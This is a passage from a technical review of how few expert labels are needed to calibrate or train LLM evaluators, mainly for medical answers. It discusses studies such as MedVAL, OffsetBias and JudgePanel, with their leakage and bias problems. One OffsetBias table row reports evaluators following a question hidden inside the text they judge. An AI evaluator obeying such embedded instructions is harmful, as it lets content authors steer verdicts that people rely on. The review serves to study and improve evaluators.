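The evaluator accepted 160 of the 300 long answers, and the physician accepted 106. Of the 200 short answers, the evaluator accepted 23 and the physician accepted 44. The evaluator seems to favour long answers, so it would make a wordy generator look better than a concise one. The fine-tuned Llama's answers were the only ones on which it clearly did better than it would have by rejecting everything.

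Belmadani and colleagues kept the training data separate from the test set, partly so that the evaluator wouldn't adapt to the generators in the test. The two sets have different questions, but a medical version of Qwen3-4B generated the training answers, and the test includes answers from both the original Qwen3-4B and a fine-tuned Qwen-4B. They don't say whether the fine-tuned model is the one that generated the training answers, but the models are closely related even if it isn't.

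The effect of SFT fits this concern. It raised accuracy by 15 points on the fine-tuned Qwen's answers and by 18 on the fine-tuned Llama's, which are also short. On the three generators that write long answers, the change ranged from −1 to +4 points. The training answers were probably short too, in which case SFT mainly helped with answers that resembled them. GRPO then added 17 to 31 points on the long answers, largely by making the evaluator reject more of them.

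Changing the training schedule affected accuracy as much as one would hope adding labels would. With the same 184 examples, GRPO alone reached 54.0% accuracy, GRPO after a brief round of SFT reached 49.2%, and GRPO after full SFT reached 71.4%. The counts for each schedule add up to 500, so Belmadani and colleagues apparently compared the schedules on the test set. The 71.4% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of three test results. The study also reports only one run of each schedule.

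The labels have had little checking. A second clinician graded ten of the test answers and agreed on nine, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. One published example suggests that some labels are debatable. The question was how to perform indirect laryngoscopy, a throat examination, and the reference answer was to use a mirror with a headlamp or a flexible endoscope. The physician accepted Gemma's answer, although the published extract has the doctor positioning an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears.

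So 100 labels were enough to turn a nearly useless evaluator into a weak one. Belmadani and colleagues don't claim much more, and they advise that none of the evaluators they tested be used alone in clinical settings.

### Adjusting the scores of a fixed evaluator

Correcting an evaluator's strictness takes few labels because there is so little to learn. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a statistical model for doing it. For a yes-or-no verdict, suppose the evaluator assigns probability *p* to "pass", and let *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The simplest version of their model then predicts

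$$P(\text{expert passes the response})=\sigma\left(\frac{z}{\beta}-\alpha\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The developer only has to fit two numbers. α corrects for leniency, and β corrects for probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious. With α = 2.2 and β = 1, for example, an evaluator's 0.99 becomes 0.92, its 0.90 becomes 0.50 and its 0.80 becomes 0.31. A five-point scale needs five numbers, four of them cut-offs between neighbouring scores.

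If experts accept 30% of a generator's answers, 20 labels estimate that share with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, 100 labels with about 5 points and 320 labels with about 3. Even 20 labels are enough to show that an evaluator that accepts 82% of the answers is too lenient. Additional labels improve the estimate less and less, because halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

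Maia Polo and colleagues tested budgets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels with six evaluators, including GPT-4.1 and two open models trained as judges. One test set had responses scored on five-point scales with detailed criteria, and the other had visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. They repeated each experiment with ten random selections of labels. The adjusted scores were consistently more accurate than the raw ones, better calibrated (events given a probability of 70% happened closer to 70% of the time) and better at predicting individual human labels. But the published results are averages over all six evaluators, so they don't show whether 20 labels were enough for each one.

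Putting the same labelled cases in the prompt helped much less. GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly with up to 80 examples, though this comparison used one evaluator and one random split.

This kind of correction can't change which of two responses the evaluator ranks first, because a higher original score always produces a higher corrected score. If an evaluator gives a dangerous answer 0.95 and a safe one 0.90, no choice of α and positive β will put them in the right order. The method suits a model that has enough medical knowledge but grades more strictly or leniently than a particular panel, as the frontier models in Buckley's comparison seemed to do.

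The full version of the model can change the order, because it also corrects for features of the response such as length or the use of bold text. But finding out which features matter takes far more data. With a tenth of one dataset (about 280 responses), Maia Polo and colleagues detected only 14% of the differences between human and model scoring that they detected with the full dataset. With half the data, they detected 60%. A developer can therefore learn from a few dozen labels that an evaluator is too lenient, but may need thousands to identify which response features it scores too leniently.

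### When more labels start to pay

More flexible methods can learn more, but they also need more labels. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compare three of them on the same data, using Qwen2.5-7B as the evaluator:

- **Dirichlet calibration** leaves the evaluator alone and recombines its probabilities for the possible ratings. On a five-point scale it fits 30 numbers.
- **Human-Residual Steering**, their own method, also freezes the evaluator's weights. It adds a small learned correction to the model's internal state at one layer, and the remaining layers then compute the rating as usual. It trains up to 115,000 numbers.
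- **LoRA fine-tuning** trains about 10 million.

The goal is to predict the spread of individual people's ratings, so if raters split evenly on a response, the prediction should too. The table shows the error of those predictions. FLASK contains scored answers to instructions, SummEval contains news summaries, and DynaSent contains sentences labelled by sentiment. The last two rows are averages over seven tests with five-point scales.

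| Test | Training items | Unadjusted | Dirichlet calibration | Human-Residual Steering | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval, coherence | 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent | 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |
| Seven tests, trained on the same benchmark | All | 1.096 | 0.489 | 0.473 | 0.450 |
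| Seven tests, trained on another benchmark | All | 1.096 | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.786 |

With 100 items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its score with the full training data on all three benchmarks. It had already reduced the error by 0.23 to 0.48, at least 95% of the reduction it achieved with the full data. On DynaSent, going from 100 to 1,000 items improved calibration by only 0.010, but improved steering by 0.023 and fine-tuning by 0.059. Fine-tuning went from the worst of the three methods to the best, so on this benchmark training the model becomes worthwhile somewhere between 100 and 1,000 items.

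The experiments used more labels than their training-set sizes suggest. Each item in FLASK and SummEval had three raters and each in DynaSent had five, so 100 items means 300 to 500 ratings. To decide when to stop training, steering and fine-tuning also used the full validation sets, which contain another 320 to 3,707 labelled items. The settings for Dirichlet calibration were chosen using only the training items, so its result with 100 items is the most realistic of the three. Lyu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

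Labels from another benchmark helped much less than labels from the same one. Transferred labels gave 60% of the in-domain improvement for calibration, 48% for fine-tuning and 39% for steering. On FLASK and SummEval coherence, two of the seven tests, 100 in-domain items gave every method a lower error than its transfer average across all seven. The comparison is loose because that average includes five other tests, but it suggests that a developer should spend a small budget on labels from the target field before looking for larger datasets elsewhere.

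A lower error on this measure doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. About 85% of SummEval's ratings for consistency and fluency are 5 out of 5, so a method can reduce its error on those criteria just by learning to predict 5. This kind of improvement wouldn't help a clinical evaluator catch rare dangerous answers.

### A 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on 679 responses

Like Belmadani and colleagues, Wang and Lee (2026) trained a general model to judge, but with more detailed labels. In *More Human, More Efficient*, they wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service website, on subjects such as careers and rehabilitation programmes, and had seven small models answer each one. Expert annotators scored the 679 responses from −2 to 2 on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and conciseness. Each response received two sets of scores, for a total of 1,358 sets and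 8,148 individual scores.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA, storing its weights in four bits each so it could run on a single consumer graphics card. To get more training examples from the data, they reworded the instructions, shuffled the order of question, context and answer, and randomly hid some unimportant words.

The table shows agreement with the annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

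| Evaluator | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with the altered copies | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, best version trained without them | 0.438 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructions only | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.2, with scored examples in the prompt | 0.047 |

The paper's abstract gives the lead over the best commercial model as 0.23, but the results give 0.33. Both figures may be inflated, because Wang and Lee describe making the altered copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same response, with the same scores, could therefore appear in both sets, and the evaluator could partly reproduce memorized scores instead of working them out. Without this problem, either lead would be impressive for a model this small.

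The version trained without altered copies is less exposed to this problem, and it still leads GPT-5-mini by 0.19. But the paper doesn't describe keeping all seven answers to a question on the same side of the split, so the evaluator had probably seen most of the test questions in training. In Singh's maths experiments, familiar questions alone raised accuracy by up to 10 points. The test set is also small, with about 68 of the 679 responses.

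The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because they worked from instructions and had no way to learn how strict these annotators were. Alpha falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Using some of the labels to fit a few cut-offs for each criterion would have made the comparison fairer. The paper also doesn't report how well the two sets of human scores agreed, so it is unclear how far above 0.577 a model could score.

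### Adapting an evaluator that can already judge

A developer who starts from a trained evaluator needs labels only for what differs in the new field. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgePanel* with Qwen3-14B. They had a panel of large models discuss pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and reach a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human vote, trained Qwen3-14B to write such discussions, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They then used LoRA to adapt copies of this evaluator to four benchmarks, with 200 to 500 further examples for each.

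| Benchmark | Test cases | Before adaptation | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 620 | 74.45% | 77.93% | 3.48 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 91.33% | 93.33% | 2.00 |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 87.54% | 89.99% | 2.45 |
| PPE | 16,038 | 45.61% | 46.69% | 1.08 |

The gains are consistent but small. The largest is 3.48 points on JudgeBench, which has the fewest cases, so it amounts to about 22 pairs. Qian and colleagues report that 200 examples were enough for an improvement and that going beyond 500 added little.

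These benchmarks are general collections, although the paper calls them domains. JudgeBench mixes knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and PPE consists of people's preferences on many subjects. None of them requires the evaluator to apply a profession's standards. The adaptation examples came from datasets related to each benchmark, so the evaluator may have learned more about what kind of wrong answer to expect than about a new subject. Adapting it to cardiology could take more labels because it would have more to learn, or could bring larger gains because its initial performance would be lower.

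The count of 200 to 500 also excludes labelled cases that were filtered out. Qian and colleagues used existing labels, had another model write wrong answers where a dataset had none, and kept only the cases on which the panel reached the right verdict. On the Chatbot Arena data, this filter kept fewer than half of 20,000 cases. At that rate, a developer would need about 1,200 expert labels to get 500 examples. The large models got the discarded cases wrong, and these are the cases where an expert's label adds the most.

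In a separate comparison, the same model gained more from labels that came with reasoning. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B scored 72.3% before fine-tuning, 76.3% after SFT on verdicts alone and 83.8% after SFT on the written discussions. On RewardBench, the scores were 86.2%, 87.8% and 89.5%. Models can write this reasoning instead of experts, but the training data will then include any mistakes in the models' explanations.

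### Label budgets compared

The table puts these results beside the smallest training sets from earlier sections.

| Study | Purpose | Expert labels | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Adjust a fixed evaluator | 20 to 320 | Better accuracy and calibration than raw scores | General text, and results averaged over six evaluators |
| Lyu and colleagues, Dirichlet calibration | Adjust a fixed evaluator | 100 items with 3 to 5 ratings each | At least 95% of the improvement from full data | General text, and may mostly learn which ratings are common |
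| Qian and colleagues | Adapt a trained evaluator | 200 to 500 per benchmark, after about 8,500 general ones | 1.1 to 3.5 points of accuracy | General benchmarks, and hard cases filtered out |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Adapt a trained translation metric | 1,000 biomedical ratings | Correlation from 0.287 to 0.313 | An older kind of model |
| Belmadani and colleagues | Teach a general model | 100 | Kappa from 0.15 to 0.36 | Accuracy barely above rejecting everything |
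| Buckley and colleagues | Teach a general model | 2 to 46 cases per task | 4 to 15 points more scores close to the physicians' | Kappa fell on one of five tasks |
| Croxford and colleagues | Teach a general model | 160 summaries, up to seven physicians each | Intraclass correlation from 0.33 to 0.56 | Still far below a prompted o3-mini |
| Wang and Lee | Teach a general model | 679 responses, scored twice on six criteria | Alpha of 0.58, against 0.25 for the best prompted model | Training and test data probably overlap |

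This table doesn't give a single number of labels that is enough, partly because the studies count labels differently. A label is a yes or no in the French study, but one of twelve scores for the same response in Wang and Lee's. The number of separate questions may matter more than the number of labels, since an evaluator learns less about a field from seven answers to one question than from answers to seven questions. The studies also report gains in different units, and converting a rise of 0.2 in kappa into points of accuracy requires the base rate.

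The number of labels needed also depends on the starting model. Buckley's 32-billion-parameter model improved with a few dozen cases, while Croxford's 8-billion-parameter model remained poor with 160 summaries. In JudgeLM's experiments, the largest model did better with 3,500 cases than the smallest did with 100,000. A developer with too few labels may gain more from switching to a larger or newer base model than from labeling more cases.

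None of the medical studies in the table varied only the number of labels. A developer can do this with their own data by training on 25, 50, 100 and 200 labels, repeating each size with several random selections, and testing every version on the same held-out cases. If kappa is still rising between 100 and 200, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off, the obstacle is more likely to be the base model, the training method or disagreement among the experts. The test set must be large enough to reveal differences of a few points, so testing may take more labels than training. In the French study, the physician graded 500 answers to test an evaluator trained on 100.

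## Labels made by another language model

A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert labels can save them for testing and have a language model label the training data. JudgeLM and GREEN were both trained on GPT-4's judgments. Nobody checks such labels individually, so the labeling model's mistakes end up in the training set. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method that checks the labels without physicians. A model deliberately degrades a text by a chosen amount, which gives the developer a second estimate of how bad the text is.

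A MedVAL evaluator works pointwise and without a reference answer. It receives a source text, such as the findings of an X-ray report, and a text that a model derived from it, such as a summary. It lists the factual inconsistencies between them and gives the derived text one of four risk levels. The same levels guide the model that plants the errors:

| Risk level | Value | Errors to plant | Consequence for the user |
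|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 0 | Nothing clinically meaningful | No expert review needed |
| 2, low | 0.33 | Subtle, unlikely to influence decisions | Review optional |
| 3, moderate | 0.67 | Could plausibly affect interpretation or decisions | Review required |
| 4, high | 1 | Could lead to unsafe decisions | Expert must rewrite the text |

### How the filter works

GPT-4o serves as both generator and validator. As the generator, it writes a clean output for each source text, unless the dataset already includes one written by an expert. It then writes another output with errors at a randomly chosen level. As the validator, it compares each output with the source and rates the risk without seeing the intended level.

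Let δ be the intended damage, *d* the validator's rating of the damaged output and *c* its rating of the clean one. The consistency score is

$$M=1-\frac{c^2+(d-\delta)^2+(d-c-\delta)^2}{6}$$

The first term grows when the validator finds fault with the clean output, and the second grows when it misjudges the damaged one. The third compares the gap between the two ratings with the intended gap. The sum reaches its maximum of 6 when *c* = 1, *d* = 0 and δ = 1, so dividing by 6 keeps *M* between 0 and 1. MedVAL adds both outputs to the training set if *M* is at least 0.9 and otherwise discards both.

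Suppose the generator aims for moderate risk (δ = 0.67), but the validator sees only low risk (*d* = 0.33) and correctly gives the clean output 0. Then

$$M=1-\frac{0^2+(-0.34)^2+(-0.34)^2}{6}\approx 0.96$$

The example passes even though the validator's rating differs from the intended level by a whole level. The validator's rating becomes the training label, so the new evaluator learns that this text is low risk and needs no review, although text at the intended level would need it.

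Using the validator's rating is still reasonable, because models often don't produce the damage they are asked for. Aali and colleagues planted errors in their test outputs in the same way, choosing each risk level about equally often. Physicians then rated 37% of these outputs as no risk, 19% as low, 19% as moderate and 26% as high, so at least one output in eight must have received a grade other than the intended one.

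With four levels, every combination that passes can be worked out. If the validator rates the clean output as no risk, its rating of the damaged output must be within one level of the intended rating. If it rates the clean output as low risk, its rating of the damaged output must be exactly as intended or one level too high. The imperfect matches that pass all score 0.96, and the highest score among the failures is 0.89, so any threshold between those two values would select the same examples.

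The filter is therefore fairly easy to pass. A validator that rated every text as no risk would pass the half whose intended level was none or low. GPT-4o passed 1,131 of 2,000 source texts, or 57%. It is much better at assessing the texts than such a validator would be, but the pass rate alone doesn't show this.

### Results against physicians' grades

The 2,000 training texts came from four tasks, 500 from each: answering questions about medication, shortening a patient's message to one question, summarising X-ray findings, and rewriting those findings for patients. The test set had 840 outputs from six tasks. Twelve physicians graded them without being told about the planted errors, and most outputs had a single grader.

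Aali and colleagues trained five models on the filtered labels. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the four risk levels. The last two columns show sensitivity and specificity before and after training, with levels 3 and 4 counted as unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8 | 42.9 | 8.6 → 91.9 | 96.0 → 56.0 |
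| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 46.5 | 67.0 → 78.8 | 65.1 → 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 52.7 | 85.8 → 83.9 | 64.3 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47.4 | 54.0 | 78.4 → 84.8 | 80.7 → 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 58.7 | 83.5 → 79.2 | 86.1 → 90.6 |
| Average F1 | 36.7 | 51.0 | | |

The gains are large and statistically significant for the three small open models, but not for the two from OpenAI. Qwen3-4B, which Aali and colleagues released as MedVAL-4B, scored higher after training than untrained models many times its size, such as MedGemma-27B (48.2%) and Llama-3.3-70B (48.0%), and came close to Claude Sonnet 4 (54.2%). These comparison models are now several generations old.

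In one published example, the source text says there is nothing to suggest pneumonia and describes calcified vessels over the aortic arch. The summary says the scan suggests pneumonia and places the calcification in the pulmonary artery. A physician rated this high risk. GPT-4o rated it low risk before training, but after training it rated it high risk and identified both errors.

Qwen3-4B raised fewer false alarms, but it also flagged a slightly smaller share of the unsafe outputs. It still misses 16% of unsafe outputs and flags 25% of safe ones. In this test, 44% of outputs are unsafe. If only 5% were, about 15% of the outputs it flagged would be unsafe.

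Other researchers use MedVAL as a metric. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) reports the share of a model's outputs that MedVAL rates as risk-free, on samples of 100 per task. This share depends directly on how lenient MedVAL is.

Aali and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a single physician on the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded. Taking the majority grade as correct, they found that GPT-4o's F1 score was no more than 5 points below the physician's. The physician's own grade counted towards the majority, which favoured the physician. The result is for GPT-4o, not for the 4-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run itself.

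### How much of the gain comes from the filter

To separate the effect of the filter from that of a strong teacher, Aali and colleagues also trained models on unfiltered labels and on labels that each model had generated itself. The table shows F1 in percent. Dashes mark results that the paper's text doesn't give.

| Model | Untrained | Own labels, all | Own labels, filtered | GPT-4o's labels, all | GPT-4o's labels, filtered |
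|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 33.4 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | – | 29.1 | 43.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | – | 43.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47.4 | – | 50.4 | 49.5 | 54.0 |

The most surprising result is that Llama-3.2-3B scored higher when trained on only the 3% of its self-made data that passed the filter than when trained on all of it. This is good evidence that bad labels can cancel out the value of a large dataset. But the evaluator was still useless, because guessing a risk level at random would score about 24% on this test. The other models gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points from their own filtered labels.

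For the open models, most of the improvement came from training on GPT-4o's unfiltered labels. Qwen3-4B gained 8.3 points from these labels and another 1.6 from filtering them. Its score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the filter's effect on this model could be due to chance. All four models did better with the filter, though, and GPT-4o Mini gained more from it than from the unfiltered labels.

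### Gains on tasks outside the training data

Three of the six test tasks did not appear in training: simplifying the conclusions of radiology reports for patients, translating summaries of hospital stays into Spanish, and turning a conversation between doctor and patient into a note. Aali and colleagues report that F1 rose by 84% on these tasks and by 65% on the three that did appear in training, though it would be surprising if training helped more on tasks it didn't cover.

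The averages are misleading because they give equal weight to 15 relative changes per group, and some of the starting scores were very low. On simplified radiology conclusions, Llama-3.2-3B went from 9.6% to 42.9%, which counts as a rise of 347%. The table shows averages recalculated from the published scores.

| Average change | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, all five models | +65% | +84% |
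| In points of F1, all five models | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Relative, without the two Llama models | +17% | +10% |
| In points of F1, without the two Llama models | +7.0 | +4.4 |

The two groups gained about the same number of points. Without the two Llama models, which had the lowest scores before training, the unseen tasks gained less. The Llama models probably learned mostly how to use the risk scale at all, a skill that carries over to any task with the same scale.

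The results for Qwen3-4B are more useful to a developer of a small evaluator. Its F1 rose by 38% on simplified conclusions and 16% on Spanish translations but fell by 11% on notes from conversations, so the average gain on unseen tasks doesn't guarantee a gain on any particular task.

The unseen tasks were also fairly similar to the training data. All of them involved medical text, and one was close to the training task of rewriting radiology findings for patients. The planted errors followed the same four instructions as in training. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) warn in *MedVAL-Bench*, the public release of the test data, that not all the errors arose naturally. In the terms used earlier, the questions changed, but the criterion stayed the same and the responses changed only partly.

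A separate test used MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes with errors to detect, instead of MedVAL's own planted errors. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% for GPT-4o and from 53.3% to 54.4% for GPT-4o Mini. The small open models weren't tested on MEDEC. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) questions what such scores mean, because a model can score well partly by tending to flag most notes or to leave most unflagged. It proposes judging models on pairs, each with a note containing an error and its correct version.

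### Physician agreement and accuracy by task

Physicians agreed with each other much more on some tasks than on others. The table compares their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with the F1 scores of two models before and after training.

| Task | In training | Physicians' alpha | Qwen3-4B, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about medication | Yes | 0.904 | 35.7 → 55.7 | 59.8 → 69.5 |
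| Shortened patient messages | Yes | 0.560 | 29.9 → 37.4 | 36.0 → 36.1 |
| X-ray summaries | Yes | 0.861 | 53.0 → 56.2 | 51.9 → 56.4 |
| Simplified radiology conclusions | No | 0.872 | 39.0 → 53.7 | 58.7 → 60.5 |
| Spanish translations | No | 0.943 | 36.4 → 42.4 | 43.9 → 48.3 |
| Notes from conversations | No | 0.830 | 55.2 → 49.0 | 61.8 → 67.3 |

Aali and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between alpha and the trained GPT-4o's F1, and conclude that the evaluator does better where experts agree more. The correlation depends entirely on the shortened messages, where both figures are lowest, and becomes −0.55 without that task. With only six tasks, and alpha based on 15 outputs for each, neither correlation is good evidence of a relationship.

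The individual tasks are more informative. A message shortened to at most 15 words has to leave something out, and physicians often disagreed about whether the omission mattered. More training data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much there, but clearer instructions to the physicians might. Physicians agreed almost perfectly on the Spanish translations, but GPT-4o scored only 48.3% and Qwen3-4B 42.4%, so the evaluators have a lot of room to improve. Part of this contrast may come from the scoring, because physicians gave 79% of the translations one of the two extreme grades, and this measure of F1 gives the rare middle grades as much weight as the common ones.

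### Does the evaluator inherit its teacher's blind spots?

The main objection to training on a model's labels is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The table shows how far MedVAL's filter prevents this for different errors, assuming that GPT-4o rates the clean output as no risk.

| Error | Result of the filter | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted at moderate risk, rated moderate | Kept | Moderate risk |
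| Planted at moderate risk, rated low | Kept | Low risk |
| Planted at moderate or high risk, missed completely | Discarded | None |
| Planted at low risk, missed completely | Kept | No risk |
| Accidental error in the clean output, missed | Kept if the damaged output also passes | No risk |

When GPT-4o plants a serious error but fails to detect it as the validator, the filter prevents a false label but doesn't supply the correct one, so the student can't learn about these errors. The filter helps even less with accidental errors, because whatever leads GPT-4o to write a false statement may also lead it to miss the error when validating.

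Agreement would be stronger evidence if unrelated models filled the two roles. But *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that even then, models may agree because they learned from the same sources, for instance when one was trained on another's outputs.

In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured inherited bias directly. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations for pairs of answers to general questions. They then tested it on pairs containing a deliberately flawed answer by GPT-4 and a better answer by another model. The table compares its accuracy on these pairs and on ordinary pairs labelled by people.

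| Training data | Flawed GPT-4 answers | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4's labels | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4's labels, only where GPT-3.5 agreed | 18.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4's labels, filtered and corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 71.5% |

Training on GPT-4's labels made the evaluator 13 points better on ordinary pairs but 14 points worse on the flawed GPT-4 answers. A developer who tested only on ordinary pairs would have missed the decline. Keeping only the cases on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed did not reduce the bias, which is evidence against relying on agreement filters to remove it.

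For the method in the last row, Liu and colleagues first trained a model on the cases where both teachers agreed and used it to discard pairs without a clear difference in quality. GPT-3.5 then listed the serious flaws in each answer and revised GPT-4's explanation to account for them. Filtering alone raised accuracy to 27.4%, revising the explanations alone raised it to 33.5%, and doing both raised it to 39.1%. Qwen2.5-7B worked almost as well as GPT-3.5 in this role, at 37.3%, so the second model doesn't have to be expensive. But all these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

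The flawed answers were meant to look convincing, so the test can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's answers from a preference for polished ones. A MedVAL evaluator may be less prone to either preference, because it compares facts in one text with a source rather than choosing between two styles. An evaluator may also favour a generator that learned from the same teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs, especially on subjective questions.

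Teacher models don't always make an evaluator more biased. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), evaluators trained on a teacher's written reasoning before GRPO were less biased than one trained on verdicts alone before GRPO. The benefit varied by teacher, and GPT-4o produced the least biased evaluator.

The best way to answer the objection is to test the student on labels the teacher didn't help make. MedVAL passes this test, at least on average, since its scores are based on physicians' labels. The student also does more than copy its teacher. On X-ray summaries, the trained GPT-4o Mini scored 63.5%, compared with 51.9% for the untrained GPT-4o. GPT-4o improved by 4 points when trained on its own filtered labels, although its sensitivity fell from 83.5% to 79.2%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a filter that lets through risk ratings one level too low would also be expected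 to lower sensitivity.

Average scores can't show whether the student misses the same errors as GPT-4o. A developer could check this by comparing the student's sensitivity on the unsafe outputs that GPT-4o rated as safe with its sensitivity on the other unsafe outputs. The physicians' grades are available to researchers, so this would need no new labels.

*MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) describes an evaluator for the benchmark of the same name, which covers medical explanations for patients. The evaluator was distilled from a teacher with 27 billion parameters, using 105,100 samples, and its test set has 26,453 held-out samples from the same benchmark. Holding samples back stops an evaluator from scoring well by memorising them, but a test that uses the teacher's labels can't reveal errors the evaluator shares with the teacher, however large the test is. Finding those errors requires independent labels.

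### Examples built to correct known weaknesses

A developer who knows how an evaluator goes wrong can have a model write training examples that target that weakness. In an early example, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset built to stop evaluators from preferring wrong answers that look good. Liu and colleagues took their flawed GPT-4 answers from this dataset.

Park and colleagues made the wrong answers in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a question similar to the original and answered it, which produced a detailed answer that didn't address the original question. A weaker model or an existing dataset supplied the right answer to the original. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specific fault, such as a false fact or a missing part, while making it look as correct as possible.

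Park and colleagues then discarded every pair that two existing evaluators both judged correctly, which left harder examples. MedVAL does nearly the reverse, keeping the examples on which models agree, and so gets cleaner labels. Without that agreement, Park and colleagues need another reason to trust their labels, which is that the writer of the bad answer was instructed to make it bad.

The final dataset had 8,504 pairs. Park and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 268,000 pairs based on human preferences, with and without the new pairs. They tested both versions on 80 handmade cases covering six biases, presenting each case in both orders.

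| Bias | Untrained | Human preferences only | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring longer answers | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| Preferring made-up content when the request lacks its text | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| Following a question hidden inside the text | 41.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| All six biases | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

The human preferences made two of these biases worse, so using labels from people doesn't always prevent them. Adding 3% more data, chosen to counter these two biases, corrected one and partly corrected the other. Accuracy on ordinary human-labelled pairs also rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

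Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples can create the opposite bias. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers, so an evaluator could learn to reject GPT-4's style even when the answer is right. They also added the data to the training data of a reward model, which outputs only a score, and its overall accuracy on the bias tests rose from 71.3% to 77.5%. But on the 12 cases where a familiar fact competes with the requested answer, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. The size of that drop is uncertain with so few cases, but the drop is still a reason to mix corrective examples with ordinary ones.

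D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, ran into the same problem with answers to scientific questions. Their evaluator reads a question, the abstracts of relevant papers and an answer based on them, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. To make bad answers, they applied fixed edits for each criterion, with a subtle and an extreme version:

| Criterion | Subtle edit | Extreme edit |
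|---|---|---|
| Relevancy | Add sentences from a related answer | Add unrelated sports news |
| Cohesion | Swap the last two sentences | Shuffle all the sentences |
| Completeness | Remove the last sentence | Also add unrelated text |
| Readability | Add informal text from a blog | Insert tweets |

The edit determines the target score, so no model has to estimate the damage. An answer with an extreme edit should score 1, and one with a subtle edit at most 3. D'Souza and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on scores that four open models had given to undamaged answers. They then used a method related to DPO to make scores that met the targets more probable than scores that didn't.

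Before training, the model often gave answers containing sports news more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. SFT on undamaged answers raised its scores further. Preference training on damaged answers alone made its scores too low, even for good answers. A mixture of the two worked, and the model gave fairly high scores to undamaged answers, about 3 to subtly edited ones and about 1 to extremely edited ones.

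These results show that the evaluator learned the targets, but not that the targets are right. Nobody compared its scores with human ones. Removing the last sentence of an answer may not make the answer incomplete, since that sentence is often a summary. The edits also leave out the mistakes that matter most in medicine, such as a wrong dose, which is harder to notice than a shuffled paragraph because the text stays fluent.

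In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) plant errors of that kind. Their list has 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Two models must first agree that a type of error fits the response. Another model then inserts the error and lists its changes, and a program checks that nothing else has changed. A final model checks that the error is present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.

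Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, then examined 117 of the resulting pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. So even after these checks, a label of "clinically significant error" would conflict with about one review in five. The two reviewers disagreed on 31% of the pairs, so some of those conflicts come from differences between reviewers rather than failures of the method. Farrow and colleagues used the pairs to test existing evaluations, but a developer could use the same process to make training data. Checking a sample of this size takes 234 reviews, no matter how many examples the model writes.

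## Labels computed from a known correct answer

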